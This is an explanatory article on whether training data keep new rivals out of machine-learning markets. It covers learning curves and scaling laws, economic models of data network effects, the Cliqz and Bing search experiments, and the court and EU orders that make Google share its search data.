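# Training data as a barrier to entry in machine learning: what small developers need and what large firms hold

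## How model quality depends on data, and when data keeps rivals out

Machine learning programs learn a task from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They usually improve with more examples, so a firm that has spent years collecting them may hold data that a newcomer can neither buy nor quickly produce. Economists, regulators and investors have argued since the early 2010s over how much this matters.

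Suppose a company has spent ten years selling software that reads scanned invoices. Its customers have corrected the software's mistakes, so it now holds a million invoices with the right answers attached. A startup with good engineers wants to sell the same kind of product but has only ten thousand. The startup is the entrant, the firm trying to join the market, and the older company is the incumbent, the firm already established in it. The startup's chances depend on how much worse a program gets with a hundredth of the data, how much customers mind, and whether the startup can find a substitute for the invoices it lacks.

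### Training, tokens and two kinds of shortage

A model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the model on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the output. After millions of these steps, a model trained on invoices can read them reasonably well. Developers then test it on invoices they kept out of training, because a model can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. Below, "error" always means error on examples new to the model.

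Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can learn from raw text by predicting what comes next in a passage, so nobody has to label the text with answers. They read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, trains the model on general text, often trillions of tokens, and requires a great deal of compute, or calculation. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as answering a shop's customers.

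An entrant may therefore lack either of two kinds of data. One is general material for pretraining, although much of that is on the public web. The other is usage data, the records of what people ask, accept, reject and correct while they use a product. A firm collects usage data from its own users as a by-product, so a firm without users gets none and cannot make up the gap by crawling the web.

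### The learning curve

The relation between data and error follows a fairly regular pattern, the learning curve:

error = E + B × D^(−β)

D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no amount of data can remove, because some invoices are illegible or some labels are wrong. B sets the size of the error that more data can reduce, and β sets how fast that error shrinks as D grows.

Suppose β is 0.3 and the incumbent's model, trained on a million invoices, has an error of 6%, of which 5 points are irreducible. The removable error at a million examples is then 1 point, which determines B and therefore the rest of the curve.

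| Training examples | Removable error (points) | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 9.0% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 7.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 6.0% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.8 | 5.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.5 | 5.5% |

Every tenfold increase in data halves the removable error, so each further batch of data improves the model less than the last, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. The incumbent cuts its error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points when it doubles its collection from one million invoices to two million, while the startup cuts its rate by 2 points by adding 90,000. But the startup begins with 9 errors in a hundred to the incumbent's 6, so its customers have 50% more corrections to make, and some of them will notice.

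The formula comes from experiment. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset and split it into subsets that roughly doubled in size, with the largest a hundred to a thousand times the smallest. At each size they searched for the model that fitted best. The experiments took roughly 50 years of computing time on graphics processors. In all four fields the error fell along a power law, the D^(−β) of the formula, with β near 0.3 for speech and images and only 0.06 to 0.09 for language. Earlier theory had predicted a β of 0.5 or 1, so real models improve much more slowly with extra data than expected.

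Hestness and colleagues divide the curve into three regions. In the first, a model has so little data that it does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers, which chose among 1,000 categories, stayed there until they had about 25 pictures of each. The second region follows the power law. The third is the floor E, which the researchers reached in toy problems but in none of the real applications.

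Part of what looks like irreducible error can go away, though, if the developer pays for a larger model. A small model runs out of capacity and stops improving however much data it gets, which is why Hestness and colleagues needed a constant like E to describe a translation model of fixed size. One speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and another with 6 million at around 860.

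Later work has mostly found the same curve. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) lists studies up to 2022 that found power laws in vision and language. It also lists a 2017 image study by Sun and colleagues in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of dataset size. Both curves have diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) predicted error from dataset size and model size together.

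The best-known formula of that kind is the Chinchilla law of 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this:

loss = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, D is the number of tokens in training, and N is the number of parameters. The added term, the one with N, means that text and model size have to grow together. A firm with a large corpus but little compute is limited by the model-size term, and a firm with plenty of compute but little text is limited by the data term. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters, about a fifth of the training text and a similar compute bill.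 They put β, the exponent on D, at 0.28, well above the figures that Hestness and colleagues had found for language. Part of the difference arises because a power law fitted without a floor comes out flatter when the data really have one.

A smaller β makes it harder for an entrant to improve by collecting more data, but it also shrinks the incumbent's lead. When β is 0.3, a firm needs ten times the data to halve its removable error. When β is 0.07, it needs about 20,000 times the data, which no newcomer and few incumbents could collect. At that value, though, an incumbent with ten times an entrant's data has only about 15% less removable error.

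Better methods can make up for a difference in data. Hestness and colleagues found that improvements in model design lower the whole curve of error against data without changing its steepness, and that just switching the training procedure lowered one language model's error by about 5%. On the curve they measured, achieving the same reduction through data alone would take roughly 70% more data.

### What "more data" can mean

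So far D has been a single number, but datasets grow along several dimensions, and a firm may be far ahead in one while gaining nothing from another.

In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's proprietary retail sales data to study how the accuracy of the company's demand forecasts depends on the number of products, N, and the number of periods for which a product has been on sale, T. Statistical theory suggests that forecast error should fall in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, so quadrupling either number should halve its part of the error. In practice, longer sales histories improved the forecasts, but adding products had essentially no effect.

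This finding weakens the view that breadth alone makes a retailer unbeatable, but it leaves the entrant's position largely open. All the forecasts come from one firm that already sold a vast range of goods, so it may have reached the point where adding products (N) barely improves accuracy. A shop with two hundred products might gain a lot from its next two hundred. The result for length of sales history (T) suggests a firmer barrier, because an entrant can buy computers and hire statisticians but must wait for a product's sales history to accumulate unless somebody sells it one. Forecast accuracy is also only an input to a retail business, and the study did not measure lost sales or lost customers.

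Records can also become richer instead of more numerous. Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, works out the simplest possible case, a forecaster who uses one variable to predict another. Let n be the number of past records and S the share of the variation in the outcome that the variable can explain. With the total variation set to 1, the value of the data is

V = S / (1 + (1/n) × (1/S − 1))

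If S is 0.5, ten records have a value of 0.45 and a hundred have a value of 0.495, and the value can't exceed 0.5 however many records there are. If a better variable or a better method of extracting the signal raises S to 0.6, the original ten records have a value of 0.56.

Colla Rizzi also finds that the relation between data and technology changes as a market matures. While both are scarce, they are complements, so better technology makes each extra record more valuable. Once either is plentiful, they become substitutes. In the one-variable case, the switch comes at about 170 records when S is 0.1 and at only three when S is 0.5. These numbers are not estimates for a real product, but the pattern suggests that a data lead hurts an entrant most while the technology is still poor, and less once a rival can get the same signal from fewer observations.

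Data can also become less useful as it ages. An invoice from 2010 may follow a layout that nobody uses now. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2020) tested this effect on text. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, on Reddit posts from different dates and measured how much current text would have given the same accuracy. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text gave the same accuracy as 50 megabytes of current text. If the invoice company stopped collecting today and its archive aged at the same rate, its error would rise from 6% to a little over 6.2% in about seven years.

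The same paper also shows theoretically that, when the world changes, even an infinite supply of old data is worth only a finite amount of fresh data, so a competitor with enough recent examples can overtake a firm with an enormous archive. Adding old data can even make a model worse. Valavi and colleagues conclude that ageing weakens the barrier that a stock of data creates, and they advise growing firms to discard the less relevant part. Their argument is persuasive about archives, but an incumbent usually has the most users and hence the largest flow of new data, so it may still have an advantage.

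Model quality also depends on rare cases, known as the tail, which are the many inputs that each occur seldom but together make up a large share of use. The economists Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that average accuracy can mislead badly when these cases matter. A film recommender loses little when it mishandles an odd request, but a driver-assistance system that is right 90% of the time has almost no value, and most of its value comes from the last fraction of a percent of accuracy. A firm that judged such a system only by its learning curve would think it was nearly finished when it still had little commercial value.

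### Barriers to entry and the smallest useful corpus

A barrier to entry is a cost or shortage that an entrant faces and the incumbent does not, and that is large enough to keep the entrant from competing. Economists have not fully settled the definition. Joe Bain, in *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), counted any advantage that lets established firms hold prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), used a stricter test, counting only costs that an entrant must bear and that firms already in the industry did not. If an incumbent once paid people to label a million invoices and a startup would have to pay the same today, there might be a barrier under Bain's definition but not under Stigler's. If the incumbent got its labels free from customers correcting mistakes, while the startup must pay for every one, the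 startup has a strong case under either definition.

Lawyers and economists disagree about how often data meet such a test. Darren Tucker and Hill Wellford argued in 2014 that big datasets create no significant barrier, partly because collecting data is easy and partly because data are non-rivalrous, meaning that one firm's use of a fact does not stop another from using it. Rubinfeld and Gal, in *Access Barriers to Big Data*, reply that this overlooks most of the points at which an entrant can get stuck. A firm has to collect data, store them, combine and analyse them, and then use them. The obstacles at each step may be technological (a unique source of data), legal (a privacy law) or behavioural (an exclusive contract that ties up a supplier). Rubinfeld and Gal also object to treating "big-data markets" as a single market. A book publisher and a sports-car maker may both want to know about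 customers, but they need different facts, and neither could use the other's dataset in place of its own.

An entrant rarely needs as much data as the incumbent has. It needs the minimum useful corpus, the smallest dataset that makes a product good enough for the first customers to buy. In the invoice example, the startup needs about 26,000 examples if buyers will accept an error of 8%, about 260,000 if they insist on 6.5%, and ten million, more than the incumbent has, if they insist on 5.5%. The same gap in data can therefore matter little or keep the startup out of the market, depending on the error customers will accept, which the formula does not predict.

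The idea of a "minimum viable corpus" comes from *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (Casado and Lauten, 2019), an essay from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casado and Lauten argue that this corpus is cheap to acquire in many business markets. A startup can crawl the web, give early users something in return for their data, reuse data from another field or generate examples with software. Beyond that point, they argue, each new piece of data costs more to find and adds less.

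Casado and Lauten's main example is a customer-support chatbot. Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs, a startup, found that the first 20% of the effort spent collecting questions covered only about 20% of what customers asked, and that coverage then leveled off at around 40%. People phrase the same complaint in many different ways, and many questions come up only once. Casado and Lauten take this as a bad sign for companies that hope to rely on a lead in data, because the leader's coverage levels off at the same point as everyone else's.

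They write as investors in startups, about business software, and rely heavily on anecdote. In one of their cases, an unnamed startup with a handful of engineers used generated data to beat two giants with decades of records. They allow exceptions for firms with exclusive sources, such as credit bureaus, and for products in which a few points of accuracy decide who wins. Their example is cancer screening, where a test that is 85% accurate would see far more use than one at 80% and would collect more data as a result.

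### When users supply the data

That last example contains a loop, which is the main reason to think an early lead might last. People generate data by using a product, the firm trains on those data to improve the product, and the better product draws more users, who generate more data. Many writers call this a data network effect. An entrant with no users has no usage data to train on, and the incumbent's product keeps improving while the entrant looks for its first customers.

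The loop can fail at any step, and Hagiu and Wright describe several ways this happens in *Is knowledge power?*. A television may record everything its owner watches, but buyers choose televisions for picture and size, so better recommendations sell few sets. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly, after which more data add almost nothing. They think this helps to explain why Nest, which made the first one, now has strong competitors. If an improvement is visible, a rival can copy the feature without having the data behind it. Sometimes rivals can also buy substitute data. VAAK, a Tokyo startup that spots shoplifters on camera, trained on 100,000 hours of shop footage, but other startups could get similar footage fairly easily.

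How well data keep rivals out also depends on whose experience they improve. Hagiu and Wright distinguish across-user learning, where one customer's data improve the product for everyone, from within-user learning, where they improve it only for that customer. Traffic predictions in Google Maps are an example of the first. A smart thermostat learns almost entirely within one user, so data from a million existing customers do not help its maker win a new one. But those existing customers are harder for a rival to lure away, because its device would have to learn their habits from scratch.

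Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price in each period. A product's value to a customer is its basic value plus an amount that grows, up to a ceiling, as the firm learns from past customers. When what a firm learns from some users improves the product for others, a firm that wins one period wins every later one, because its lead only grows. Both firms know what winning is worth and can sell below cost to win. An entrant that starts with less data may still take the market if it has more left to learn or a better learning algorithm, because it gains more from each customer and can afford a larger discount.

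A small developer needs somebody to pay for the discount. Firms in the model have no fixed costs, and everyone has full information about everyone else. But a startup with eighteen months of cash may lose a competition that it would win if its investors were patient enough.

Combining the two kinds of learning makes an incumbent safest. A customer who has to leave personal history behind in order to switch will want to be where the product will improve most, which means where other customers are going. Beliefs about who will win then help to decide who does. Hagiu and Wright think that Google's search engine probably benefits from this even though trying another one costs nothing. (How much click data a search engine needs is a separate, measurable question, and the next section takes it up.)

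Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, are much gloomier about entrants. In their model two firms take turns to invest in quality, and the cost of an improvement of size x is

cost = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

Here D is the firm's share of users in the previous period (no longer the amount of data), γ measures how hard innovation is for any firm, and α measures how much user data help. If α is 0.8, the data-dependent part of the cost per unit of improvement is 0.08 for a firm with 90% of users and 0.72 for its rival with 10%, nine times as much.

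A market where user data lower the cost of innovation tips towards one firm from almost any starting point. The smaller firm stops investing because it knows that the leader can match whatever it does at a lower cost, and the leader then stops as well. The leader goes on gathering data, but Prüfer and Schottmüller describe these data as a barrier and no longer an input to innovation, since the leader holds them in reserve in case the rival comes back. Better technology may not save an entrant, because it faces the same threat of retaliation. Hiring away the leader's engineers does not help much either, because the user data stay with the leader.

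The two models differ on whether quality has a ceiling. Hagiu and Wright assume in their basic version that a firm eventually learns all it can from its customers, and a follower can then catch up. Prüfer and Schottmüller put no upper limit on quality, but they grant that if there were one, the smaller firm could catch up as the leader approached it. The learning curve supports a ceiling for any fixed task, since no amount of data takes error below E. Invoices look like a roughly fixed task. The case for a ceiling is less clear for a product whose task keeps changing, because last year's ceiling may no longer apply and the firm with the most users sees each change first.

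### Ways around a data gap

An entrant that lacks data still has several ways to proceed.

Transfer learning applies what a model learned from one large dataset to another task that has little data. For example, a startup can take a model that somebody else trained on general documents and fine-tune it on ten thousand invoices. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Synthetic data are training examples that a model or a simulator produces. More compute can substitute for data up to a point, because a developer can train a larger model or train on the same small corpus many times.

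Data sharing gives the entrant access to the incumbent's records, by agreement or by order of a regulator. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, it removes the mechanism that makes the market tip, because both firms then face the same costs. Hagiu and Wright agree that giving the weaker firm more data to learn from usually helps customers, but they add that a firm that expects to have to share its data later has less reason to win customers with low prices now, and those customers may end up worse off.

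## Web search: how much click data a small search engine needs

Web search is a good market for measuring a data gap because Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide, and every search leaves a record of what somebody asked and which result they chose. Economists have used these records, along with a few experiments, to find out how much worse a search engine gets when it has fewer records.

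### How clicks become rankings

A search engine relies mainly on an index of web pages, which it builds by crawling the web, and a query log, which records the pages people clicked after each query. If most people who searched for "weather" last month picked the same page, the engine has good reason to rank that page first for the next person. A new search engine can pay to build an index, but its query log grows only as people search.

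A click log helps most when many people type the same query, but most queries are rare. These rare queries are called the tail of web search. If one person a week types a particular query, then after a month four people may have clicked on three different pages, one of them by mistake, and the engine has almost no basis for ranking one page above another.

Engines can partly make up for having few clicks on a query by using clicks from similar queries. Somebody who searches for "Lady Gaga best hits" probably wants the same pages as somebody who searches for "Lady Gaga best songs", so the engine can pool the clicks from both. But pooling needs click data too, because one of the main signs that two queries mean the same thing is that people click on the same pages after both.

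### The Cliqz experiment

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of click data using Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich that promised its users privacy. Cliqz kept its index and algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of click data the algorithm could use. This avoids the problems of comparing a small search engine with Google, whose index and algorithm also differ, or comparing popular queries with rare ones, which may be harder to answer.

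Cliqz collected clicks through its own browser and an extension for the Firefox browser. Both sent back anonymised records of what people searched for and chose, whichever search engine they were using, so Cliqz could learn from choices its users made on Google and Bing. From October 2017, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, included the extension in 1% of Firefox downloads in Germany.

For the experiment, Cliqz sorted a week of German users' queries from April 2020 by frequency and split them into five groups. The researchers drew 1,000 queries at random from each group. Cliqz then answered all 5,000 at 12 levels of data, from 100% down to 10% in steps of 10 percentage points, then at 1% and 0.1%.

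To reduce the amount of click data, Cliqz multiplied every click count by the chosen fraction and rounded down. A page with ten clicks keeps five at the 50% level, one at 10% and none at 1%. The supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* gives an example with three related queries and four pages.

| Query | Page | Clicks with all the data | Clicks with half the data |
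|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | C | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | D | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 4 |

Now somebody types a fourth query that resembles the other three. With all the data, B has six clicks, A has five, and C and D have two each, so the engine lists B, A, C and D. With half the data, A and B have two each and the other pages have none, so the engine lists only A and B, with A now first. Halving the data has removed 11 of the 15 clicks, because all five single clicks have disappeared and rounding down has cut each count of five to two.

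The same reduction in data barely affects a popular query. If two pages have 1,000 and 300 clicks, keeping 1% of the clicks leaves them with 10 and 3, and the better page stays on top.

Two research assistants and 563 people hired online then rated the results for 493 of the queries. They gave each list of top five results a score from 1 (as bad as no results) to 7 (completely satisfied). The lists came from Cliqz at five of the data levels, and from Google and Bing, and the raters did not know which engine had produced which list. None of the results were personalised to the searcher.

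The table gives the average ratings when Cliqz had all its data. The last column shows how much Cliqz's rating rose when its data went from 50% to 100%, after a statistical adjustment for differences between assessors and between queries.

| Query group | Searches per week, average | Share of traffic | Cliqz | Bing | Google | Cliqz's gain from the last doubling of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
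| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 | 0.00 |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 | 0.03 |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 | 0.05 |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 | 0.13 |
| Rarest 75% | 1.0 | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 | 0.31 |

For the three more popular groups of queries, the ratings rose until Cliqz used about 20% of its data and then largely flattened. Cliqz answered the most popular queries as well with 10% of its data as with all of it. The third group, however, gained about another 0.3 points between 20% and 50%. With all its data, Cliqz came within about 0.2 points of Google in all three groups, so a small firm's algorithm could nearly match the leader's when it had enough clicks.

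The two rarest groups of queries make up 74% of traffic, and their ratings were still rising at 100% of the data. Google's ratings were about 0.6 points lower for the rarest queries than for the most popular, while Cliqz's were 1.4 points lower. Weighted by traffic, the two rarest groups account for about 93% of Cliqz's overall rating gap with Google.

Some of this deficit came from blank pages, which Klein and colleagues rated 1. Cliqz returned nothing for 3% of the rated queries when it had all its data and for half of them when it had 1% of it, while Google and Bing always returned something. When Klein and colleagues kept only the queries that Cliqz could answer at all five data levels, its gap with Google on the rarest queries shrank from 1.0 points to about 0.5. Those queries are probably easier, but the remaining gap is still more than double the gap for popular queries.

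The researchers also checked the pattern without human assessors, by counting how many of Cliqz's top five results matched Google's at each of the 12 levels. The overlap stopped growing at about 20% of the data for popular queries but kept growing for rare ones. Even for the most popular queries it levelled off at around 65%, although the assessors liked both engines' answers about equally. Many queries have several good answers, so an entrant does not have to return the same results as Google.

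### What the experiment leaves open

Nobody knows whether more data would have brought Cliqz level with Google, because the experiment could only test smaller amounts of data than Cliqz had. As a rough estimate, if every further doubling of data added 0.31 points on the rarest queries, Cliqz would catch up after a little more than three doublings, or with about nine times its data. In the next group of queries, at 0.13 points per doubling, it would need six doublings, or 64 times its data. Diminishing returns would raise both figures, and quality might stop improving before Cliqz caught up.

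Google may also have an algorithm that is particularly good at rare queries. In the experiment, Cliqz's answers got worse when it lost data and nothing else changed, so data explain some of the difference between the two engines. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rest comes from Google's engineers, index or data centres.

Klein and colleagues call their estimate conservative for two reasons. First, Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm at each data level, so the algorithm had still been trained on all the data even when it could look up only 1% of the click counts. A company with that little data would also have a worse algorithm. Second, shrinking every count in proportion leaves out the noise of a small sample. When 1,000 and 300 clicks become 10 and 3, the ratio between the pages barely changes, whereas in a real sample of 13 clicks chance might narrow the lead or occasionally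 reverse it.

For rare queries, however, part of the steep rise probably comes from rounding down. When the data are cut to 90%, every page with one click loses it, whereas a company that lost a tenth of its records would keep about nine in ten such clicks. The estimate may therefore not be conservative in the groups that matter most. The direction of the finding seems reliable, but its exact slope seems less certain.

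In the same week as the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing its browser and search engine, so it never used the result.

### Other measurements of the data effect

In *Scale Effects in Web Search*, He, Kannan and colleagues (2017), most of them at Microsoft, analysed hundreds of billions of searches on two large search engines and reached a similar conclusion about the shape of the curve. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which users click on a result. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for popular queries, but much of that difference could arise because popular queries are easier.

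To separate the two explanations, He and colleagues followed queries that started out rare and later caught on, with fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months and between 1,000 and 2,000 over the year. There were about 8,000 such queries on one engine and 10,000 on the other. Their click-through rate started at around 70% and rose by about 2 percentage points over the first thousand clicks. About 98% of clicks went to pages the engine had already crawled, and this share did not change as the queries aged, so the improvement came mostly from the engines getting better at putting the right page near the top, not from new pages appearing on the web.

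Even two points can matter because, as He and colleagues point out, customers notice only the part of quality on which engines differ. If an entrant could reach 60% with standard methods and the leaders are at about 70%, 2 or 3 points is 20 to 30% of the difference. The 60% is their illustration, not a measurement, but the argument applies to any market where most of the product is easy to copy.

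Data from related queries also helps. Grouping queries by the pages people clicked on reduced 1.1 billion seemingly unique queries to about 118 million separate intentions, and experiments with less data found far fewer links between queries. The first person to search for "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant" got excellent results on both engines, because many other people had already searched for each part of the phrase. An engine therefore has more to go on for a rare query than the query's own count suggests. A larger log also helps with queries nobody has typed before, so an entrant has more trouble closing the gap one query at a time.

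The economists Maximilian Schäfer and Geza Sapi found the same kind of effect at Yahoo. In *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020), they report that results for a keyword improve when more users search for it. In the published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), they add that the engine learns more from each additional user when it has more data about every user. An estimate that counts only searches may therefore understate the leader's advantage. A search engine like Cliqz, which attracts people by promising not to track them, gives up the longer histories that would speed its learning.

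These studies all measure what happens as clicks build up. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, instead tested what happens when a smaller firm loses suggestions it buys from a larger one. The smaller firm was a Chinese technology company whose app completes queries as people type, and it bought some of its suggestions from the country's leading search engine. Over 108 days in 2021, the researchers randomly split about 2.4 million users into two groups and removed the search engine's suggestions for one. The ranking algorithm and the screen stayed the same.

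Users without the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often and used the search button, which lets people skip the suggestions, 5.7% more. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions causes a 1.85% fall in clicks on the top search result, so the 4.6% fall would reduce clicks on the top result by a little under 1%.

The loss also shrank from between 8% and 9% in the first three weeks to around 4% by the end. New users showed the same trend as old ones, so people were probably not just getting used to worse suggestions. The loss was smaller for queries that users had already typed many times, which suggests that the company was catching up as it collected its own data. Buying suggestions from the leader had apparently slowed that process, because users who clicked on them gave the company less information about its own suggestions.

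This is encouraging for an entrant, but the company's suggestion feature had about 100 million monthly users, far more than a startup could expect, so its own data accumulated quickly. The company also bought finished suggestions rather than raw clicks, so the 4.6% reflects the value of both the leader's data and its algorithm, and no one outside the leading firm can separate the two.

### Habit, defaults and the value of Google's data

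Better results attract users only if people try the search engine and notice the difference. Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, and many of its users have never seriously tried another. If habit and defaults explain most of its market share, then giving its data to rivals would do little to reduce that share.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this by paying people to switch. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 American desktop users through an online survey panel and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. About 96% used Google for most of their searches. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who kept the extension until the experiment ended two months later.

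Researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine and told them how to change it. Only 1.2% moved to Microsoft's Bing. The researchers offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. After the two weeks, they asked those who had switched to choose again, without payment, and 33% stayed with Bing. The main difference between the two groups was that the second had used Bing. In a later survey, 66% of those who had stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

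A third group got $10 to change their default search engine to Bing for only two days, and 81% took the offer. Nobody reminded them to change back. Two months later, 46% of those who had switched were still on Bing. When the researchers asked some of them why, 42% said they had forgotten or that changing back was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing.

The researchers also tested how much users care about ranking quality. For some people who had switched to Bing, the extension reversed the order of the results on every page, so that the best ones usually came last. Those users rated Bing's results lower, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 9 points. A search engine can apparently get much worse without losing most of its users in the short run.

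To estimate what data are worth to Bing, Allcott and colleagues studied its internal logs for about 44,000 new queries and fitted this curve:

click-through rate = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here n is the number of earlier searches for the same query, and the rate is the chance that a user clicks the top result. The starting rate is α, β measures how much data help, and θ sets how quickly returns diminish. They estimated β at 0.0056 and θ at 0.95, which makes the curve almost logarithmic. Each doubling of searches adds roughly half a percentage point, whether from 100 to 200 or from 5,000 to 10,000. To avoid confusing better results with changes in who was searching, they used only the changes in click-through rate that followed from changes in the top result.

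On this curve, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. The researchers then put the curve into a model of how people choose between the two engines and simulated several policies for the American desktop market.

| Scenario | Google's market share | Gain to consumers, dollars per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | 0 |
| Google shares its click data | 88.9% | 0.01 |
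| Chrome users must choose an engine | 87.6% | 0.07 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | 0.06 |
| Users are attentive, well informed and can switch freely | 75.7% | 5.92 |
| The same, and Google shares its click data | 75.6% | 5.94 |
| Bing is the permanent default | 50.0% | −72.91 |

Data sharing has almost no effect in this model because it improves Bing only slightly and users hardly respond to the improvement. Getting people to try Bing has a much larger effect. Even with every obstacle removed, Google keeps about three quarters of the market, so most of its users seem to prefer it.

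Allcott and colleagues describe the data-sharing result as more speculative than their others. It comes only from new queries, and they had to extrapolate to popular ones. The main version of the estimate does not apply clicks from one query to another, although a version that does gave similar numbers. The experiment left out phones, where changing the default may be harder, and its participants were better educated and had higher incomes than Americans in general. Three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and one has done litigation consulting for Google.

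Google has long taken a similar view of its own data. Hal Varian, its chief economist at the time, argued in 2015 that returns to data in search diminish quickly, so extra scale adds little to the quality of results. Microsoft, by contrast, told the European Commission that getting enough data to build an effective search engine would be a significant barrier to entry. Each position serves the interests of the company that holds it. Varian's claim fits the Cliqz results for popular queries, where extra clicks soon stopped helping. But it concerns how much Google would gain from more data, while an entrant needs to know how much it loses by having far less.

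The measured effects are fairly close. Allcott and colleagues calculate that, on their curve, a query gains 1.5 points when it goes from 300 searches to 1,900, while He and colleagues find a gain of about 2. Between one search and 5,000, the curve gives a gain of 6.1 points, compared with 3 to 5 in Schäfer and Sapi's work. The disagreement is mostly about how much a point or two matters to users, and Klein and colleagues offer some market evidence. Microsoft made a huge investment in Bing's algorithm by adding ChatGPT in February 2023, but global market shares barely moved through September 2024. They take this as a sign that algorithms alone cannot overcome a lack of data. The Bing experiment suggests another explanation, which is that people who never open Bing cannot find out that it has improved.

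The estimate for Bing is also of little use for judging a company as small as Cliqz. Bing already had about 11% of American desktop searches in the model, and it returned results for every query in the German test. Rare queries make up less of its traffic too. About 39% of searches on Bing are for queries that come up fewer than 100 times in a year, while 74% of the traffic in the Cliqz data came from queries that averaged about one search a week. The cut-offs differ, but a query that looks unique in a small engine's data may well be common on a large one. Cliqz's users sometimes got an empty page, whereas Bing's users, who tolerated reversed rankings for two weeks, still had the right answer somewhere on the page.

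## The orders that make Google share its search data

A federal court in Washington and the European Commission, which enforces EU competition rules, have both ordered Google to share search records with its competitors. The court issued its order in September 2025 as the remedy in an antitrust case, and the Commission set its terms in July 2026. These orders are the largest attempt so far to remove a data barrier by law. Google is challenging both in court and does not have to start sharing in Europe until January 2027.

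### What the American court found about scale

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. Google had paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the exclusive default search engine, and those contracts covered about half of all American searches. Each of those searches gave Google a record that its rivals did not get.

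Mehta (2025) describes the resulting gap in *United States v. Google LLC*. Americans enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on phones. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched on Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. In the 2024 ruling, Mehta wrote that Microsoft would need more than 17 years to gather the queries that Google gathers in 13 months. Data collected over that long would be largely out of date.

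The 93% figure somewhat overstates what Bing is missing. It counts two wordings of the same request as different phrases, although an engine can pool the clicks from both. The figure also covers only how many phrases each engine received and doesn't measure how good its results were.

Google argued that it owed its scale to having built the best search engine, and that it already had 80% of searches before the period in question. Mehta partly agreed, crediting Google's engineers and noting that Microsoft had missed the move to phones. But he also found that the contracts had contributed significantly to the monopoly, with Google's share rising from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020. He declined to calculate how much of Google's data came from the illegal contracts, since no precedent required it.

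This mixed finding on causes limited the remedy. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because he could not attribute enough of its dominance to illegal conduct. He let Google keep paying for default placement, but not for exclusivity, because a ban might badly hurt the companies that receive the money. He ordered Google to share data, but narrower datasets than the government had asked for.

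### What American rivals get

Under the final judgment, Google must give rivals a one-time snapshot of its search index and a limited supply of user-interaction data, the records of what people searched for and what they did with the results. Google must also sell them search results and search ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms, to show users while they build their own technology. Mehta left out data about ads because the government had not shown how sharing it would increase competition. Google also does not have to share the signals it uses to rank pages.

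A rival can use the snapshot to find pages its own crawler has missed, but the snapshot goes out of date and does not show which pages Google considers good. The rival has to work that out from the interaction data. Because the supply of that data is limited, the rival needs its own users to keep its ranking current.

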